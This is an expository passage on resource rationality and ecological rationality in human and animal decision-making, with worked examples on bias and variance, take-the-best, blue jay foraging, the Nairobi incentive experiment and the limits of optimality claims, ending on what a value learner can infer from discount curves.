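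The 4.7 points count as a rational saving only if people found the three-second waits that unpleasant. Callaway and colleagues used each person's behaviour to estimate how many points avoiding a click was worth to them, so the experiment is a better test of where people looked than of how long they kept looking. It still gave some evidence about stopping. The best policy is to stop mainly when one route is well ahead of the next best, and people responded to that lead much less strongly than they should have.

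In the first experiment, the best policy usually resembled best-first search, which always explores the route that looks most promising so far. The optimal model best described 45 people and some version of best-first search best described 41 others, so the experiment could hardly show whether people were optimising or following a good fixed rule. The second experiment distinguished these possibilities by changing where the large rewards and penalties lay. The best policy was to check the first step of every route before going deeper when they came at the start, and to follow one route all the way down when they came at the end. People changed their strategy accordingly, which no single fixed rule can explain.

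When Callaway and colleagues let people click anywhere, people looked at the far end of the routes first if the large rewards were there, as the model predicted. But when rewards were equally variable everywhere, people preferred to work forwards from the spider. On 92.4% of their clicks they had already revealed the step before, compared with 75.5% for the optimal model. This preference barely lowered their scores. It also appeared in a task about booking hotels for a road trip, where the optimal model predicted people's searches best only after the researchers built the preference into it. People may find it easier to imagine a journey in order, in which case the model left out a real source of mental effort, but the preference could equally be a habit.

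People can score well without thinking in the way the theory describes. In earlier planning research that Lieder and Griffiths summarise, people achieved about 86% of the best possible trade-off between decision quality and time, yet their individual planning steps agreed with the best strategy only about 55% of the time. Many different steps must have been nearly as good as the best one. A high score is therefore weak evidence about which procedure people are using, and researchers who want to identify the procedure have to observe the individual steps.

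Some of the remaining inefficiency disappears with practice. In three experiments on choosing between strategies, Lieder and Griffiths found that people who began by thinking too little or too much learned to adjust how much they thought, and that people learned to match their strategy to the problem. But practice helps only if people come across the better procedure. In *Toward a normative theory of (self-)management by goal-setting*, Singhi, Mohnert and colleagues (2023) studied a simulated farm where crowding grows by itself unless the manager brings it close to zero. They modelled managers who look only one step ahead and had a computer test about 100,000 possible subgoals for them. The best subgoal, which included getting rid of crowding first, raised the simulated managers' average score from 0.069 to 0.696. Giving the same subgoal to people in an online experiment also improved their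 performance. These people had been able to follow a better procedure all along, so their unaided play was not resource-rational by the strict formula. It may have been by the lenient version, because finding the subgoal took far more computation than following it.

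## When does the environment make a simple rule better than a full calculation?

The shortcuts described so far are worth using because thinking takes time and effort. In *Homo Heuristicus*, Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009) go further, arguing that simple rules that ignore part of the available information can sometimes predict more accurately than methods that use all of it, even when gathering and processing information takes no time or effort. They call this a less-is-more effect. There is typically a point beyond which more information makes predictions worse, though this doesn't mean that the least information is best.

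### Bias, variance and noise

The argument rests on a standard result in statistics. Suppose someone learns from a limited sample of past cases and then predicts a new one. Averaged over all the samples they might have seen, the squared error of their prediction splits into three parts:

error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias here is a statistical term for the gap between the truth and the average prediction across all possible samples, and it doesn't imply a mistake. Variance is how much the prediction changes from one sample to another. Noise is the unpredictable variation in the new case, which no method can remove.

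Suppose a bus journey takes 32 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 6 minutes. One passenger always predicts 30 minutes. Her bias is −2 and her prediction never varies, so her expected squared error is 4 + 0 + 36 = 40, however many journeys she has made. Another passenger predicts the average of the n journeys he has made. His prediction has no bias but has a variance of 36/n, so his expected squared error is 36/n + 36. A third passenger starts from 30 and moves towards his own average by the fraction that minimises his expected squared error.

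| Journeys so far | Always predict 30 | Predict the average so far | Best blend of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 72 | 39.6 |
| 3 | 40 | 48 | 39.0 |
| 9 | 40 | 40 | 38.0 |
| 36 | 40 | 37 | 36.8 |

The fixed guess predicts better than the average when there are fewer than nine journeys to learn from, and worse when there are more than nine, even though the guess is wrong and the average is unbiased. The guess does have to be roughly right. If the true average were 40 minutes, the fixed guess would have an error of 136, and a passenger who had made a single journey would already predict better.

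Gigerenzer and Brighton show the same thing with curve fitting. They took 30 noisy observations from an invented temperature pattern that followed a cubic curve. A quadratic can't reproduce a cubic, so it is biased, but it predicted new temperatures better than a polynomial of degree 10. The degree-10 polynomial could match the true pattern exactly, but it also fit the noise.

### Take-the-best, step by step

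The best-known rule of this kind is take-the-best, which Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein proposed in 1996 for judging which of two things is larger, more expensive or more frequent. It uses cues, which are yes-or-no facts that bear on the question. A cue's validity is the share of correct answers it gives when the two options differ on it. The person checks the cues from most to least valid, stops at the first one on which the options differ, and picks the option that cue favours.

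Suppose a person is judging which of two cities has more people. They have seen 20 pairs in which only one city had a team in the top football league, and that city was the larger in 18 of them, so this cue has a validity of 0.9. Having a university has a validity of 0.7, and having an airport has a validity of 0.6. Being the capital is the most valid cue, so the person starts with it. Neither city A nor city B is the capital, so they move on to football. A has a team and B doesn't, so they stop and answer A. They never consider that B has a university and an airport and A has neither. Someone using tallying, which counts the cues on each side, would have answered B.

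If the cues are independent pieces of evidence, their odds multiply, and stopping at the team cue gives the same answer as using all three. The team favours A by 9 to 1, while the university (7 to 3) and the airport (6 to 4) together favour B by 3.5 to 1, so A is still more likely. With validities of 0.8, 0.75 and 0.7, the team would favour A by only 4 to 1 and the other two cues would favour B by 7 to 1, so take-the-best would pick the less likely city. Konstantinos Katsikopoulos and Laura Martignon proved that take-the-best is optimal if the cues are independent in this sense and the log-odds of each cue exceed the sum of the log-odds of all the cues after it.

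That proof assumes the person already knows the validities. It shows when take-the-best can match a full calculation, but take-the-best can beat one only by learning better from limited data.

### Contests with regression

Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein compared take-the-best, tallying and multiple regression on 20 datasets, with questions such as which of two Chicago high schools has the higher dropout rate. They fitted each method to some of the data and tested it on the rest. Regression, which estimates the best weight for every cue, fitted the old cases better than tallying, but both take-the-best and tallying were more accurate than regression on new cases, on average. Take-the-best needed 2.4 cues per decision, compared with 7.7 for the other two. When Gigerenzer's group asked audiences at talks to guess the result, experienced decision theorists consistently expected take-the-best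 to do 5 to 10 percentage points worse than regression.

The datasets may have put regression at a disadvantage. Parpart, Jones and Love explain in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors* that the original researchers converted each measurement to a yes or no by splitting it at the median. A regression predicting house prices could therefore use whether a house was larger than the median, but not how large it was.

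In 2003, Nick Chater and colleagues compared take-the-best with stronger methods, including a neural network and a decision-tree algorithm. On the city problem, take-the-best matched or beat them when it learned from up to 40% of the cities, but did worse when it learned from more. Gigerenzer and Brighton report a reanalysis by Brighton, who noticed that the test cases had included the training cases, which favours methods that memorise. When he tested the methods only on new cases, take-the-best outperformed the others at every sample size. However, Parpart and colleagues reanalysed the house-price data and found that take-the-best did better than regression after 20 training comparisons, but worse after 100.

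Take-the-best's advantage seems to come from ignoring how the cues overlap. One variant recalculates each cue's validity using only the pairs that earlier cues left undecided. This is more exact in principle, but each estimate rests on fewer pairs. On the city problem, the variant did no better than the complex methods. Gigerenzer and Brighton then compared the two versions in two artificial environments where they knew the true pattern. Take-the-best predicted better in one, where every cue was as strongly correlated with the answer as it could be. It predicted worse in the other, where the cues were uncorrelated with each other, even though it had no bias there. Variance accounted for almost all of the difference in both environments, so a proof that take-the-best is unbiased in some environment is poor evidence that it will predict well there.

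Simple rules are most likely to beat a full calculation when observations are few and noisy. Early work on tallying found that it did well when regression could explain no more than roughly half of the variation in the outcome, when there were at most about ten cases per cue, and when the cues were correlated.

Investing often meets these conditions. Harry Markowitz won a Nobel prize for working out how to choose an optimal portfolio, but he split his own retirement savings equally between the funds on offer. Victor DeMiguel and colleagues compared equal division with 14 optimising methods on seven investment problems, giving those methods 120 months of past data. Equal division came first on one measure of risk-adjusted return and fifth on another, and none of the optimising methods consistently earned more. Equal division requires no estimates, whereas Markowitz's method, with 25 funds,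 requires estimating 25 average returns and 325 variances and covariances from those 120 months of data.

### Is less information really better?

When data are scarce, regression is a weak benchmark for simple rules because it doesn't use prior knowledge. In the bus example, the best blend of the fixed guess and the average beat both at every sample size. Parpart and colleagues show that take-the-best and tallying are also extremes on a scale, with better methods in between.

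Tallying is a limiting case of a regression model that is given the direction of each cue in advance and has a prior that favors small weights. A parameter η sets how small. As η approaches zero, the data lose their influence and all the weights shrink, but they also become equal. The expected size of each weight, divided by η, approaches √(2/π), or about 0.80. With an η of 0.01, every cue would have a weight of about 0.008, almost regardless of the data. Only the relative weights matter in a choice between two options, so the model gives the same answers as tallying. When η is very large, the preference for small weights has no influence and the model becomes an ordinary regression, except that the direction of each cue is still fixed.

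Take-the-best requires a prior that suppresses information about how the cues overlap. When this prior is infinitely strong, the model learns each cue's validity separately, as a person using take-the-best would. The model still needs a way to decide from several cues, so Parpart and colleagues add the rule of following only the strongest one. With a majority vote instead, the same prior produces tallying. The prior therefore explains why take-the-best ignores correlations between cues, but not why it uses only one cue.

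Parpart and colleagues then varied the strength of these priors on the same 20 datasets. They reproduced the less-is-more effect. With 10 or 20 training comparisons, take-the-best beat ordinary regression in 18 datasets and tallying beat it in 11. But a prior of intermediate strength did best in all 20 datasets. Regression also beat tallying once it was given the direction of every cue, which suggests that some of tallying's success came from regression getting cue directions wrong in small samples. Someone who knows that bigger houses usually cost more wouldn't make that error.

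They conclude that giving information little weight is better than ignoring it. This contradicts Gigerenzer and Brighton's claim that minds would gain nothing from complex strategies where there is a less-is-more effect, even if those strategies took no effort. It doesn't contradict the finding that simple rules often beat standard statistical methods on small samples.

The right intermediate strength is hard to find. In the bus example, the passenger does best after three journeys by moving his prediction a quarter of the way from 30 to his own average. The best fraction depends on how wrong the guess of 30 is, which he doesn't know. If he moves more than halfway, he does worse than the woman who always predicts 30. Parpart and colleagues found the best strength by trying about 20 values and comparing their scores on the test cases, but a person would have to choose one beforehand. They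 also found that the best strength was much the same for small and large training samples, so people with long experience of one kind of problem might be able to learn it.

Brighton (2020) objects to using optimality as the standard at all. A Bayesian method is optimal relative to stated probabilities, and he argues that in environments where nobody can quantify the uncertainty, procedures should be judged by how well they predict. The intermediate models also predict well, at least on these datasets and when the strength is well chosen. It is still unclear whether the brain can run anything like them. If it can't, part of the case for simple rules is again that they save computation.

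### Rules shaped by foraging

A strong prior helps only if it suits the environment. People and animals can acquire suitable priors through learning or natural selection. When a problem is new and people don't yet know which cues to trust, many wait until two cues agree before answering, and Natalia Karelaia showed that this works well if looking up cues takes little effort. The most detailed evidence about natural selection's role comes from animals looking for food.

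*The Adaptive Nature of Impulsivity* (Stevens and Stephens, 2010) describes a woodpecker searching a tree for insects. Each insect takes longer to find than the last, but flying to a new tree also takes time. If the bird gathers an amount g(t) in t seconds and needs τ seconds to reach the next tree, its long-term rate of intake is g(t)/(τ + t). The stay that maximizes this rate is longer when trees are further apart. Animals of many species do stay longer in a patch of food when the next one is further away.

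Animals look much less sensible when they choose in the laboratory between a smaller, sooner reward and a larger, later one. Pigeons and rats often take the smaller one even when waiting would bring in more food overall, and the gap between trials, which corresponds to travel time, has almost no effect on their choices. David Stephens and Dack Anderson suspected that both results came from a single short-sighted rule, which is to take whichever option gives the most food per second, counting only the time until that food arrives.

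Suppose a jay travels for 30 seconds to a patch, waits 5 seconds and gets two pellets. It can then leave, or stay another 25 seconds for two more. If it always leaves, it gets two pellets every 35 seconds, or 3.4 a minute. If it always stays, it gets four every 60 seconds, or 4 a minute. Leaving means travelling before it eats again, so a jay using the short-sighted rule compares two pellets in 25 seconds for staying with two in 35 seconds for leaving, and makes the better choice by staying.

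In the laboratory version, the jay waits 30 seconds and then chooses between two pellets after 5 seconds and four pellets after 30. The amounts and total times are the same as before, but the 30-second gap now comes before the choice, so the rule leaves it out. Two pellets in 5 seconds is a much higher rate than four in 30, so the jay takes the two and ends up with 14% less food.

The rule works in patches whatever the numbers. If B₁ is the food the animal gets on arrival, after a wait of t₁, and B₂ is the extra food for staying another t₂, then staying is better in the long run when

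(B₁ + B₂)/(τ + t₁ + t₂) > B₁/(τ + t₁)

Multiplying out and cancelling B₁(τ + t₁) from both sides leaves

B₂/t₂ > B₁/(τ + t₁)

which is the short-sighted comparison itself.

In 2001, Stephens and Anderson tested blue jays on both versions, matching the food and the times across a range of treatments. In the patch version, the jays' choices closely followed the long-term rate. In the laboratory version, the same differences in long-term rate had only a weak effect, and the jays took the smaller, sooner option more often in almost all conditions.

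The short-sighted rule might even yield more reward than a direct comparison of long-term rates. If animals judge time by Weber's law, they can tell 3 seconds from 5 more easily than 11 from 13, so adding the same 8-second gap to both delays makes the comparison harder. This resembles the bias–variance argument, except that the variance comes from the animal's sense of time instead of a small sample.

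In *Impulsiveness without discounting*, Stephens, Kerr and Fernández-Juricic (2004) present this account as an alternative to the theory that delay itself makes food less valuable. They also describe more exactly which choices suit a short-sighted rule. An animal usually has some default activity, such as searching for food, and occasionally gets a chance to interrupt it. It goes back to the default whether or not it takes the chance, so it loses much less by looking only a short way ahead. Choices about what to eat or whom to mate with can also have this structure.

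### What would establish a mismatch?

On this account, the laboratory result is a mismatch, meaning that a rule is used in an environment unlike the one selection or learning adapted it to. Such explanations are easy to invent, because we can imagine a past environment in which almost any mistake would have helped. The jay experiment is more convincing because Stephens and Anderson specified the rule, derived where it should succeed and fail, and changed the structure of the choice while keeping the food and the times the same. If the jays had done equally badly in both versions, that would have counted against the explanation.

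The evidence is weaker for the claim that jays use the same rule in both settings. Stephens and McLinn (2003), in *Choice and context*, tested it directly with blue jays, and their first experiment did not support it. They concluded that if there is a single rule, it is probably more complex. Their second experiment kept the total delay the same but varied how much of it was travelling and how much was waiting in the patch, which made no detectable difference. This fits the idea that a jay in a patch treats the two as one delay. Stevens and Stephens mention only the second result when they discuss this study. Leaving out the first makes the evidence for a mismatch look stronger than it is, because jays that used a separate, worse rule in the laboratory would also have done well in one version and badly in the other.

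A mismatch explanation also needs evidence about the natural environment that is independent of the behaviour it is meant to explain. Stevens and Stephens think that choices between two mutually exclusive rewards are probably rare in nature. This is plausible, but confirming it would require recording the choices that wild jays face. Stevens and Stephens criticise the hazard explanation on similar grounds, because almost nobody has measured how often wild animals lose food to interruptions.

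Comparing species lets researchers predict a difference before testing for it. Animals from rich environments should be less willing to wait, since they have better options elsewhere. Bonobos live among more plentiful food than chimpanzees do, and they were less patient in repeated laboratory choices, as predicted. But this is only one pair of species, and they differ in many other ways.

When researchers explain human decisions this way, they often describe the rule too vaguely for the explanation to be proven wrong. Gigerenzer and Brighton note that psychologists have used "representativeness" to explain both why people expect a run of reds at roulette to end and why they expect a basketball player's scoring streak to continue. A label that vague, combined with an imagined ancestral environment, could explain any result.

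Measuring the environment can change how we interpret an apparent error, as an experiment on letters shows. In 1973 Tversky and Kahneman asked people whether each of the consonants K, L, N, R and V appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. Two thirds of people chose the first position for most of the five, but all five are more common in the third. Tversky and Kahneman attributed the error to people finding it easier to think of words by their first letter. However, most consonants are more common in the first position, so the five were an unusual sample. Someone who had learned the general pattern would do well on most consonants and badly on these.

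Peter Sedlmeier, Ralph Hertwig and Gigerenzer repeated the test in 1998 with many more letters. Neither the number of words people could think of nor how quickly they thought of the first one predicted their judgments. The judgments roughly followed the true frequencies but were too high for low frequencies and too low for high ones. Blending a rough memory of each letter's frequency with a typical value would produce this pattern. Suppose a letter comes first in 45% of the words that have it in first or third place, and the figure for a typical consonant is 60%. Someone who goes halfway between the two will estimate 52.5% and wrongly judge that the letter is more often first than third, even if the same blending makes their estimates more accurate across the whole alphabet.

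## Can the claim that a bias is optimal be tested?

A theorist who is free to choose a person's beliefs and goals, and the value of their time and effort, can make almost any behaviour optimal. In the earlier example, each mental sample favours the better of two options 70% of the time and the person follows the majority. If a correct choice is worth 1, the best number of samples is one when the time and effort each sample takes are worth more than 0.042, three when they are worth between 0.026 and 0.042, and five when they are worth between 0.019 and 0.026. Every odd number is best for some value of time and effort. A researcher who infers that value from the number of samples someone took will therefore always find that the person took the best number.

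### The flexibility objection

In *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience*, Bowers and Davis argue that theories that explain behaviour as the best inference from prior beliefs and evidence are unfalsifiable. Modellers can adjust the priors, the likelihoods (how probable the evidence is under each hypothesis) and the utility function in many arbitrary ways until the model fits. Resource rationality gives the theorist even more freedom. Lieder and Griffiths say that the adjustable parts of a traditional rational model are the prior, the data and the utility function, and that their approach adds the person's computational resources and the penalty for using them.

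Suppose someone values a 10% chance of $25 at $3.40 instead of $2.50. Noisy coding can explain this as the best use of an imprecise signal, if the person's best estimate of the probability is 13.6% and they multiply it by $25 correctly. A shortage of time could also explain it, if the person knows that the chance is exactly 10% but has time to imagine only a few draws, and does best by imagining the $25 more often than it would really come up. Both accounts make $3.40 optimal, but they contradict each other about whether the person is imprecise in perceiving the probability or in calculating the value.

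In a commentary on Lieder and Griffiths, the psychologist Dobromir Rahnev points out that a pattern like this might not be optimal. People could have a milder distortion of probability and a poor decision rule. For example, the person could perceive the chance as 12%, which would make the lottery worth $3.00, and add 40 cents out of habit.

Observing more choices helps only up to a point. Suppose the same person also treats a 90% chance as 86.4%, and that their estimates blend a noisy signal with a typical value. The two answers then imply a weight of 0.91 on the signal and a typical value of 50%, so a third answer could contradict the model. But the weight depends only on the size of the noise relative to the spread of the prior. Noise of 3 percentage points with a prior spread of 9.5 gives the same average estimates as noise of 6 points with a spread of 19. Researchers could measure the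 noise separately by checking how much the person's answers vary when a question is repeated. They could then work out the prior and compare it with the probabilities the person actually encounters.

Rahnev wants models with no free parameters, in which researchers fix each person's distortion of probability before testing whether their decisions are optimal. He says very few papers do this. He and Rachel Denison had earlier reviewed research on perceptual decisions and concluded that suboptimal performance is the norm, even though laboratory tasks are far simpler than most real problems. Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus object that the brain's architecture always limits what it does, so the claim that people do the best they can within those limits is empty unless the limits are clearly specified.

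### Optimality as a method

In *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs (and What Those Beliefs Actually Are)*, Griffiths, Chater and colleagues (2012) replied that Bowers and Davis had misdescribed why researchers build Bayesian models and hadn't compared the approach with specific alternatives. They defended using optimal solutions to explain what a mental process is for. Bowers and Davis (2012) answered that, in practice, researchers also treat a model's success as evidence that people are close to optimal.

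Lieder and Griffiths gave a similar defence when *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published their article alongside its critics' commentaries. They use the assumption of optimality to search an endless range of possible mechanisms, and they say that proving people rational was never the goal. Even a successful model shows only that the assumption is useful. They also say that researchers should either have evidence for any limit they assume or test it. Their procedure lets researchers stop revising a model once they have made reasonable attempts to represent the limits accurately, even if people still fall well short of the optimum. An analysis can therefore end with the conclusion that people are not resource-rational. Some analyses have ended this way, including one that found that people gather too much evidence in perceptual tasks.

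Lieder and Griffiths accept a suggestion by Cvetomir Dimov that researchers can assume optimality to discover which limits people face. This is a good defence of the method but a poor one of the claim that any particular bias is optimal, because the data used to infer the limits can't also show that people are optimal within them.

A theorist can also defend a claim of optimality by changing the environment it assumes. Davis and Marcus observe that people can greatly improve their memories with training, for instance by imagining items along a familiar route, so ordinary memory can't be the best a human brain can do. Lieder and Griffiths reply that memory may be optimal for problems that mattered in our evolutionary past, such as navigation, at the expense of remembering ten-digit numbers. That may be true, but it needs evidence about past environments, which the memory failure itself doesn't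 provide.

Another exchange shows how much can depend on an unmeasured quantity. Eric Mandelbaum and colleagues described an illusion in which a 250-gram box lifted alone feels heavier than the same box and two 30-gram boxes lifted together. They argued that no sensible inference could make a part seem heavier than the whole. Lieder and Griffiths responded with a model in which people estimate volume and density, pull each estimate towards a typical value, and multiply the two.

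Suppose the typical volume is two boxes and the typical density is 177 grams per box, halfway between the stack's density and the heavy box's. If people shift their estimates halfway to the typical volume but only a fifth of the way to the typical density, the single box seems to weigh 353 grams and the stack 295, so the box seems heavier, as in the illusion. If they shift halfway on both, the box seems to weigh 320 grams and the stack 350, and the illusion disappears. So a rational inference could produce the illusion, but whether it does depends on how precisely people judge volume and density, which someone would have to measure.

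Lieder and Griffiths also acknowledge that researchers may mostly analyse behaviour that already looks roughly rational and may leave failed analyses unpublished. They had seen no evidence of this but thought it plausible for any new method.

### What makes a test strong

Not knowing the cost of a sample matters less if the researcher keeps it fixed and changes something else, such as the value of a correct choice. If someone takes three samples when a correct choice is worth 1, and that number is optimal, each sample must cost them between 0.026 and 0.042. At that cost, they should take between five and nine samples when a correct choice is worth 2. If they still take three, no fixed cost can make three optimal in both cases.

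A theorist could still say that the person cannot take more than three samples. Wei Ji Ma and Michael Woodford note in their commentary that a hard limit on a resource and a penalty that grows with its use predict different responses to a change in the environment, so the theorist has to choose between them before seeing the data. The strongest test would be to measure the limit in a separate task, work out the best behaviour under that limit, and then change the limit to see whether the deviation moves by the predicted amount. The amount matters because almost any theory in which thinking takes effort predicts that people will think harder for a larger reward.

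Few studies do all of this. Lieder's group derived its heuristic for choosing among bets before it had the data, and researchers have changed what people had reason to expect by clustering the proportions of dots or making an experimenter unreliable. But each study covered only one kind of behaviour. To test whether a shortage of effort explains biases more generally, researchers need to change the reward for effort in studies of several biases.

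### A month's income for a correct answer

In *Cognitive Biases*, Enke, Gneezy and colleagues did this with 1,236 students in Nairobi, where they could afford bonuses that were very large by local standards. Each student answered two questions about one bias for no bonus, and then two questions about another. For the second pair, the experimenters drew one question at random, and a correct answer to it earned either 130 Kenyan shillings ($1.30) or 13,000 shillings ($130). The median student's monthly income was 12,000 shillings. The questions without a bonus always came first, so the cleanest comparison is between the two bonus sizes, which the researchers assigned at random.

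One type of question tested whether people neglect base rates. In a group of women, 1% have breast cancer. A scan is positive for 80% of those who have it and for 9.6% of those who don't. Of 10,000 women, about 80 with cancer and about 950 without it have a positive scan, so a woman with a positive scan has a 7.8% chance of having cancer. Most people give much higher figures. Students also answered a version with frequencies and a diagram.

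In the card task, students had to check a rule, such as "every card with an even number on one side is green on the other." If the cards show 3, 8, green and brown, they should turn over the 8 and the brown card, but people often turn over the green one. In a more familiar version, people had to decide which drinkers in a bar to check for breaking the age limit.

Other questions had a tempting wrong answer. For example, if a bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together, and the bat costs 100 shillings more than the ball, how much does the ball cost? Many people say 10 shillings, but the correct answer is 5.

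| Task | Seconds per question, small bonus | Extra seconds, large bonus | Correct, small bonus | Change, large bonus (points) | Largest gain the data allow (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions with a tempting answer | 157 | 56 | 38% | +9.9 | 18 |
| Base rates, as probabilities | 303 | 142 | 11% | −2.7 | 4 |
| Base rates, as frequencies | 369 | 191 | 25% | +7.5 | 18 |
| Cards, abstract | 175 | 52 | 19% | −4.8 | 3 |
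| Cards, drinking age | 106 | 29 | 59% | +2.8 | 14 |

The large bonus made students spend 39% longer on the questions overall, but only the improvement on questions with a tempting answer was statistically significant. The last column gives the upper end of the 95% confidence interval, which rules out all but small improvements on the two abstract tasks and is less conclusive about the others.

The fourth bias was anchoring. Students produced a number near 20 or 80 from the last digit of their phone number and their year of birth, then estimated quantities such as how many minutes light takes to get from the Sun to Jupiter. Raising the anchor by 60 raised their estimates by about 29 with the small bonus and 30 with the large one.

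Before seeing the results, 45 researchers and 23 Harvard students expected, on average, that performance would improve by about 25% between no bonus and the small one, and by another 25% between the small bonus and the large one. A 1999 survey might have made them more cautious. In it, Colin Camerer and Robin Hogarth found no replicated study in which higher incentives alone made violations of rationality disappear.

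### What unchanged errors rule out

These results are strong evidence against the idea that people make such errors mainly because the answers aren't worth the effort. Among students with the same bonus, spending an extra minute on a question was associated with about one percentage point more accuracy. If the extra minute caused the improvement, it was worth 65 shillings on average to a student with the large bonus, since each question had a one in two chance of counting. Someone who earned the median income by working 160 hours a month would need about 50 minutes to earn that much. The students would have had to intensely dislike thinking to stop because the extra effort wasn't worth it.

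It seems more likely that they thought they had finished. On a scale from 0 to 7, their average confidence was 6.2 for both the card task and the questions with a tempting answer, and it hardly rose with the bonus. Enke and colleagues suggest that solving many of these problems depends more on looking at them the right way than on effort. Earlier studies found that high stakes do move behaviour towards the selfish, rational prediction in ultimatum games, where one player proposes how to split some money and the other can reject the offer. Players in these games can see which choice pays more without any special method.

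A resource-rational account can allow for this limit, because it compares only procedures that the person can carry out. A student who doesn't know how to combine a base rate with a test result can't do it, however large the bonus. So the experiment counts against accounts in which people could avoid the error by spending more effort, but not against accounts in which the error comes from missing knowledge or noisy signals. Large bonuses can also make people perform worse because of the pressure, which might hide some of the benefit of thinking longer.

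Changing how a problem was described affected accuracy much more than multiplying the bonus by 100. Across all bonus levels, students got 14% of the abstract card problems right and 57% of the drinking-age problems, which have the same logical structure. On base-rate problems, 11% of answers were right when the problem gave probabilities and 26% when it gave frequencies. This suggests that how people represent a problem limits them more than how hard they try, though the drinking-age version might also help by prompting people to look for cheats.

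A commentary by Vikranth Bejjanki and Richard Aslin gives a similar example from child development. Several studies had found that children under about 8 to 12 are poor at combining different sources of information. When Bejjanki and Aslin simplified such a task, six- and seven-year-olds combined what they saw with what they had learned as well as adults did. The complexity of the earlier tasks therefore probably caused at least some of the errors children made in those studies.

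If a theorist blames an error on missing knowledge only after a bonus has failed to help, the flexibility objection applies again. But this explanation can be tested separately. If people lack the right method, teaching it to them should reduce the error even if the bonus stays the same. If noise in perception causes the error, a lesson should help less than a clearer or longer look at the problem.

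Lieder's account of anchoring is the clearest case of a theory that makes a prediction about incentives. It holds that people stop adjusting when more accuracy isn't worth the time, and Enke and colleagues say their study rejects it. In the earlier example about water boiling on Everest, the best number of steps was eight. If accuracy became 100 times as valuable, the best number would be 29, and the bias should almost vanish. The students in the study spent only 24% longer on the anchoring questions when the stakes were higher.

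The value of a correct answer to the students probably rose much less than 100-fold. They worked about as long for no bonus as for 130 shillings, so something else must have been motivating them. Suppose being right was already worth 2,000 shillings to a student. Each question had a one in two chance of counting, so a correct answer was worth 2,065 shillings in total with the small bonus and 8,500 with the large one, about four times as much. The best number of steps in the Everest example would then rise from eight to 14, which is still 75% more thinking.

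The experiment is a weaker test of whether more thinking reduces anchoring, because the students did only a little more thinking. If every step removes the same fraction of the bias, 24% more steps would reduce the effect of a 60-point difference in anchors from 29 points to about 25. The margin of error on that effect was more than 9 points, so the experiment could easily have missed the change.

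Lieder's own experiments found that anchoring did respond to incentives. *Using Resource-Rational Analysis to Understand Cognitive Biases in Interactive Data Visualizations* (Wesslen, Markant and colleagues, 2020) reports that people in those experiments estimated when a bus would arrive, so they may have had more relevant knowledge than students estimating how long light takes to reach Jupiter. Lieder's theory also predicts that payment will help less when people can't tell which way to adjust. The students had to say whether the answer was above or below the anchor before estimating it, but many may have been guessing. The Nairobi result is therefore better evidence against the claim that people choose the best amount of adjustment than against the claim that they adjust step by step.

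### The cost of choosing a procedure

The formula for resource rationality subtracts the effort of running a procedure but not the effort of finding it. Someone deciding whether to take one mental sample or three could spend more effort on that question than the better answer would save. They could then ask how long to spend on the question, and so on without end.

This is why Lieder and Griffiths leave the choice of procedure mostly to evolution and learning. They add that finding the ideal amount of thought for every decision would be even harder than making every decision optimally. Even a resource-rational person will therefore sometimes act too quickly and sometimes think for too long, and should be judged by how well their way of choosing procedures works on average. Lieder and Griffiths make this argument in reply to Davis and Marcus, who had cited drunk driving and people who die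 taking selfies as evidence against the theory.

A few bad decisions can't refute a claim about an average, but the theorist now has to specify which situations to average over, and could adjust that choice too to fit the data. Matteo Colombo, another commentator, asks how far short of the optimum a person has to fall before the shortfall counts as irrational. Lieder and Griffiths propose working out the best way to choose procedures with limited resources. This would set a standard, but researchers would then need to know what resources people have for choosing procedures, as well as for using them.

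The regress stops if people inherit or learn a way of choosing that they don't deliberate about. But it may not be the best one, and Ma and Woodford point out that people can learn only so much about their environment from limited experience. For example, suppose a person tried taking one mental sample and taking three, and always found out whether they had been right. The difference in accuracy would reach twice its standard error only after about 215 decisions with each number of samples, far more than people make about pensions.

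### When adaptation is intractable

Even with complete information about the environment, finding the best heuristic can take too much computation. The accuracy of take-the-best, for example, depends on the order in which a person checks the cues. Ten cues have about 3.6 million possible orders. A computer that checked a billion orders a second would need 77 years to check every order of 20 cues and about 490 million years for 25.

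Michael Schmitt and Laura Martignon proved in 2006 that finding the cue order with the fewest errors is NP-hard. A method that was fast in every case would also give fast solutions to a large family of problems for which nobody has found a fast method, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. Schmitt and Martignon also proved that, if none exists, no fast method can guarantee an error count within any fixed multiple of the minimum. Ordering the cues by validity is easy, but it doesn't guarantee an error count close to the minimum.

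Iris van Rooij and co-authors extended this kind of analysis to a set of heuristics, and showed that adapting the set to an environment can also be intractable. This is a problem for ecological rationality as much as for resource rationality, because each heuristic may be quick to use, but evolution or learning still has to find a good set. As the number of cues grows, searching every possible order of them soon takes more time than even evolution has had.

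Some theorists respond that people only behave as if they had solved the optimisation problem. Van Rooij and co-authors examined several versions of this reply and concluded that none avoids the difficulty. Some process in the brain, or in its evolutionary history, has to produce the optimal behaviour, and no realistic process can solve an intractable problem in general.

These proofs are about the hardest cases. Real environments may have structure that makes adaptation easier, such as a few cues that are much better than the rest. A theorist who relies on such structure has to specify it, and can then check whether real environments have it. Evolution and learning could also find good heuristics without finding the best ones. Researchers can test that weaker claim by comparing the procedures people use with others those people could plausibly have learned.

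## What can a value learner recover from choices?

A person chooses $100 now over $130 in ten days, and their other choices fit the discount curve 1/(1 + kt), where t is the delay in days and k = 0.2 per day. A value learner that has fitted this curve can predict how they will respond to similar offers. It can't yet infer what they want, because the curve could result from a preference for early rewards, a belief that promises often fail, or an imprecise estimate of what the later money will be worth.

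### Three readings of one curve

On this curve, $130 in ten days is worth about $43 now, and the person would need $300 in ten days to give up $100 today. If the cause is taste, they care less about money the later it comes, and guaranteeing the payment would not change their choice. If the cause is doubt about the hazard, they think there is a one in three chance that the promise will still hold in ten days. A guarantee they fully believed would remove their only reason for taking the $100, so they should wait for the $130. If the cause is noise, they picture distant money poorly and shrink their estimate of its value towards zero, so a clearer presentation should make them more willing to wait.

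The table gives the amount in ten days that is exactly as good as $100 now, assuming the curve has a single cause. The last column is for a presentation that halves the variance of the error in the person's picture.

| Cause of the curve | Original offer | Guaranteed payment | Clearer presentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taste | $300 | $300 | $300 |
| Doubt | $300 | $100 | $300 |
| Noise | $300 | $300 | $200 |

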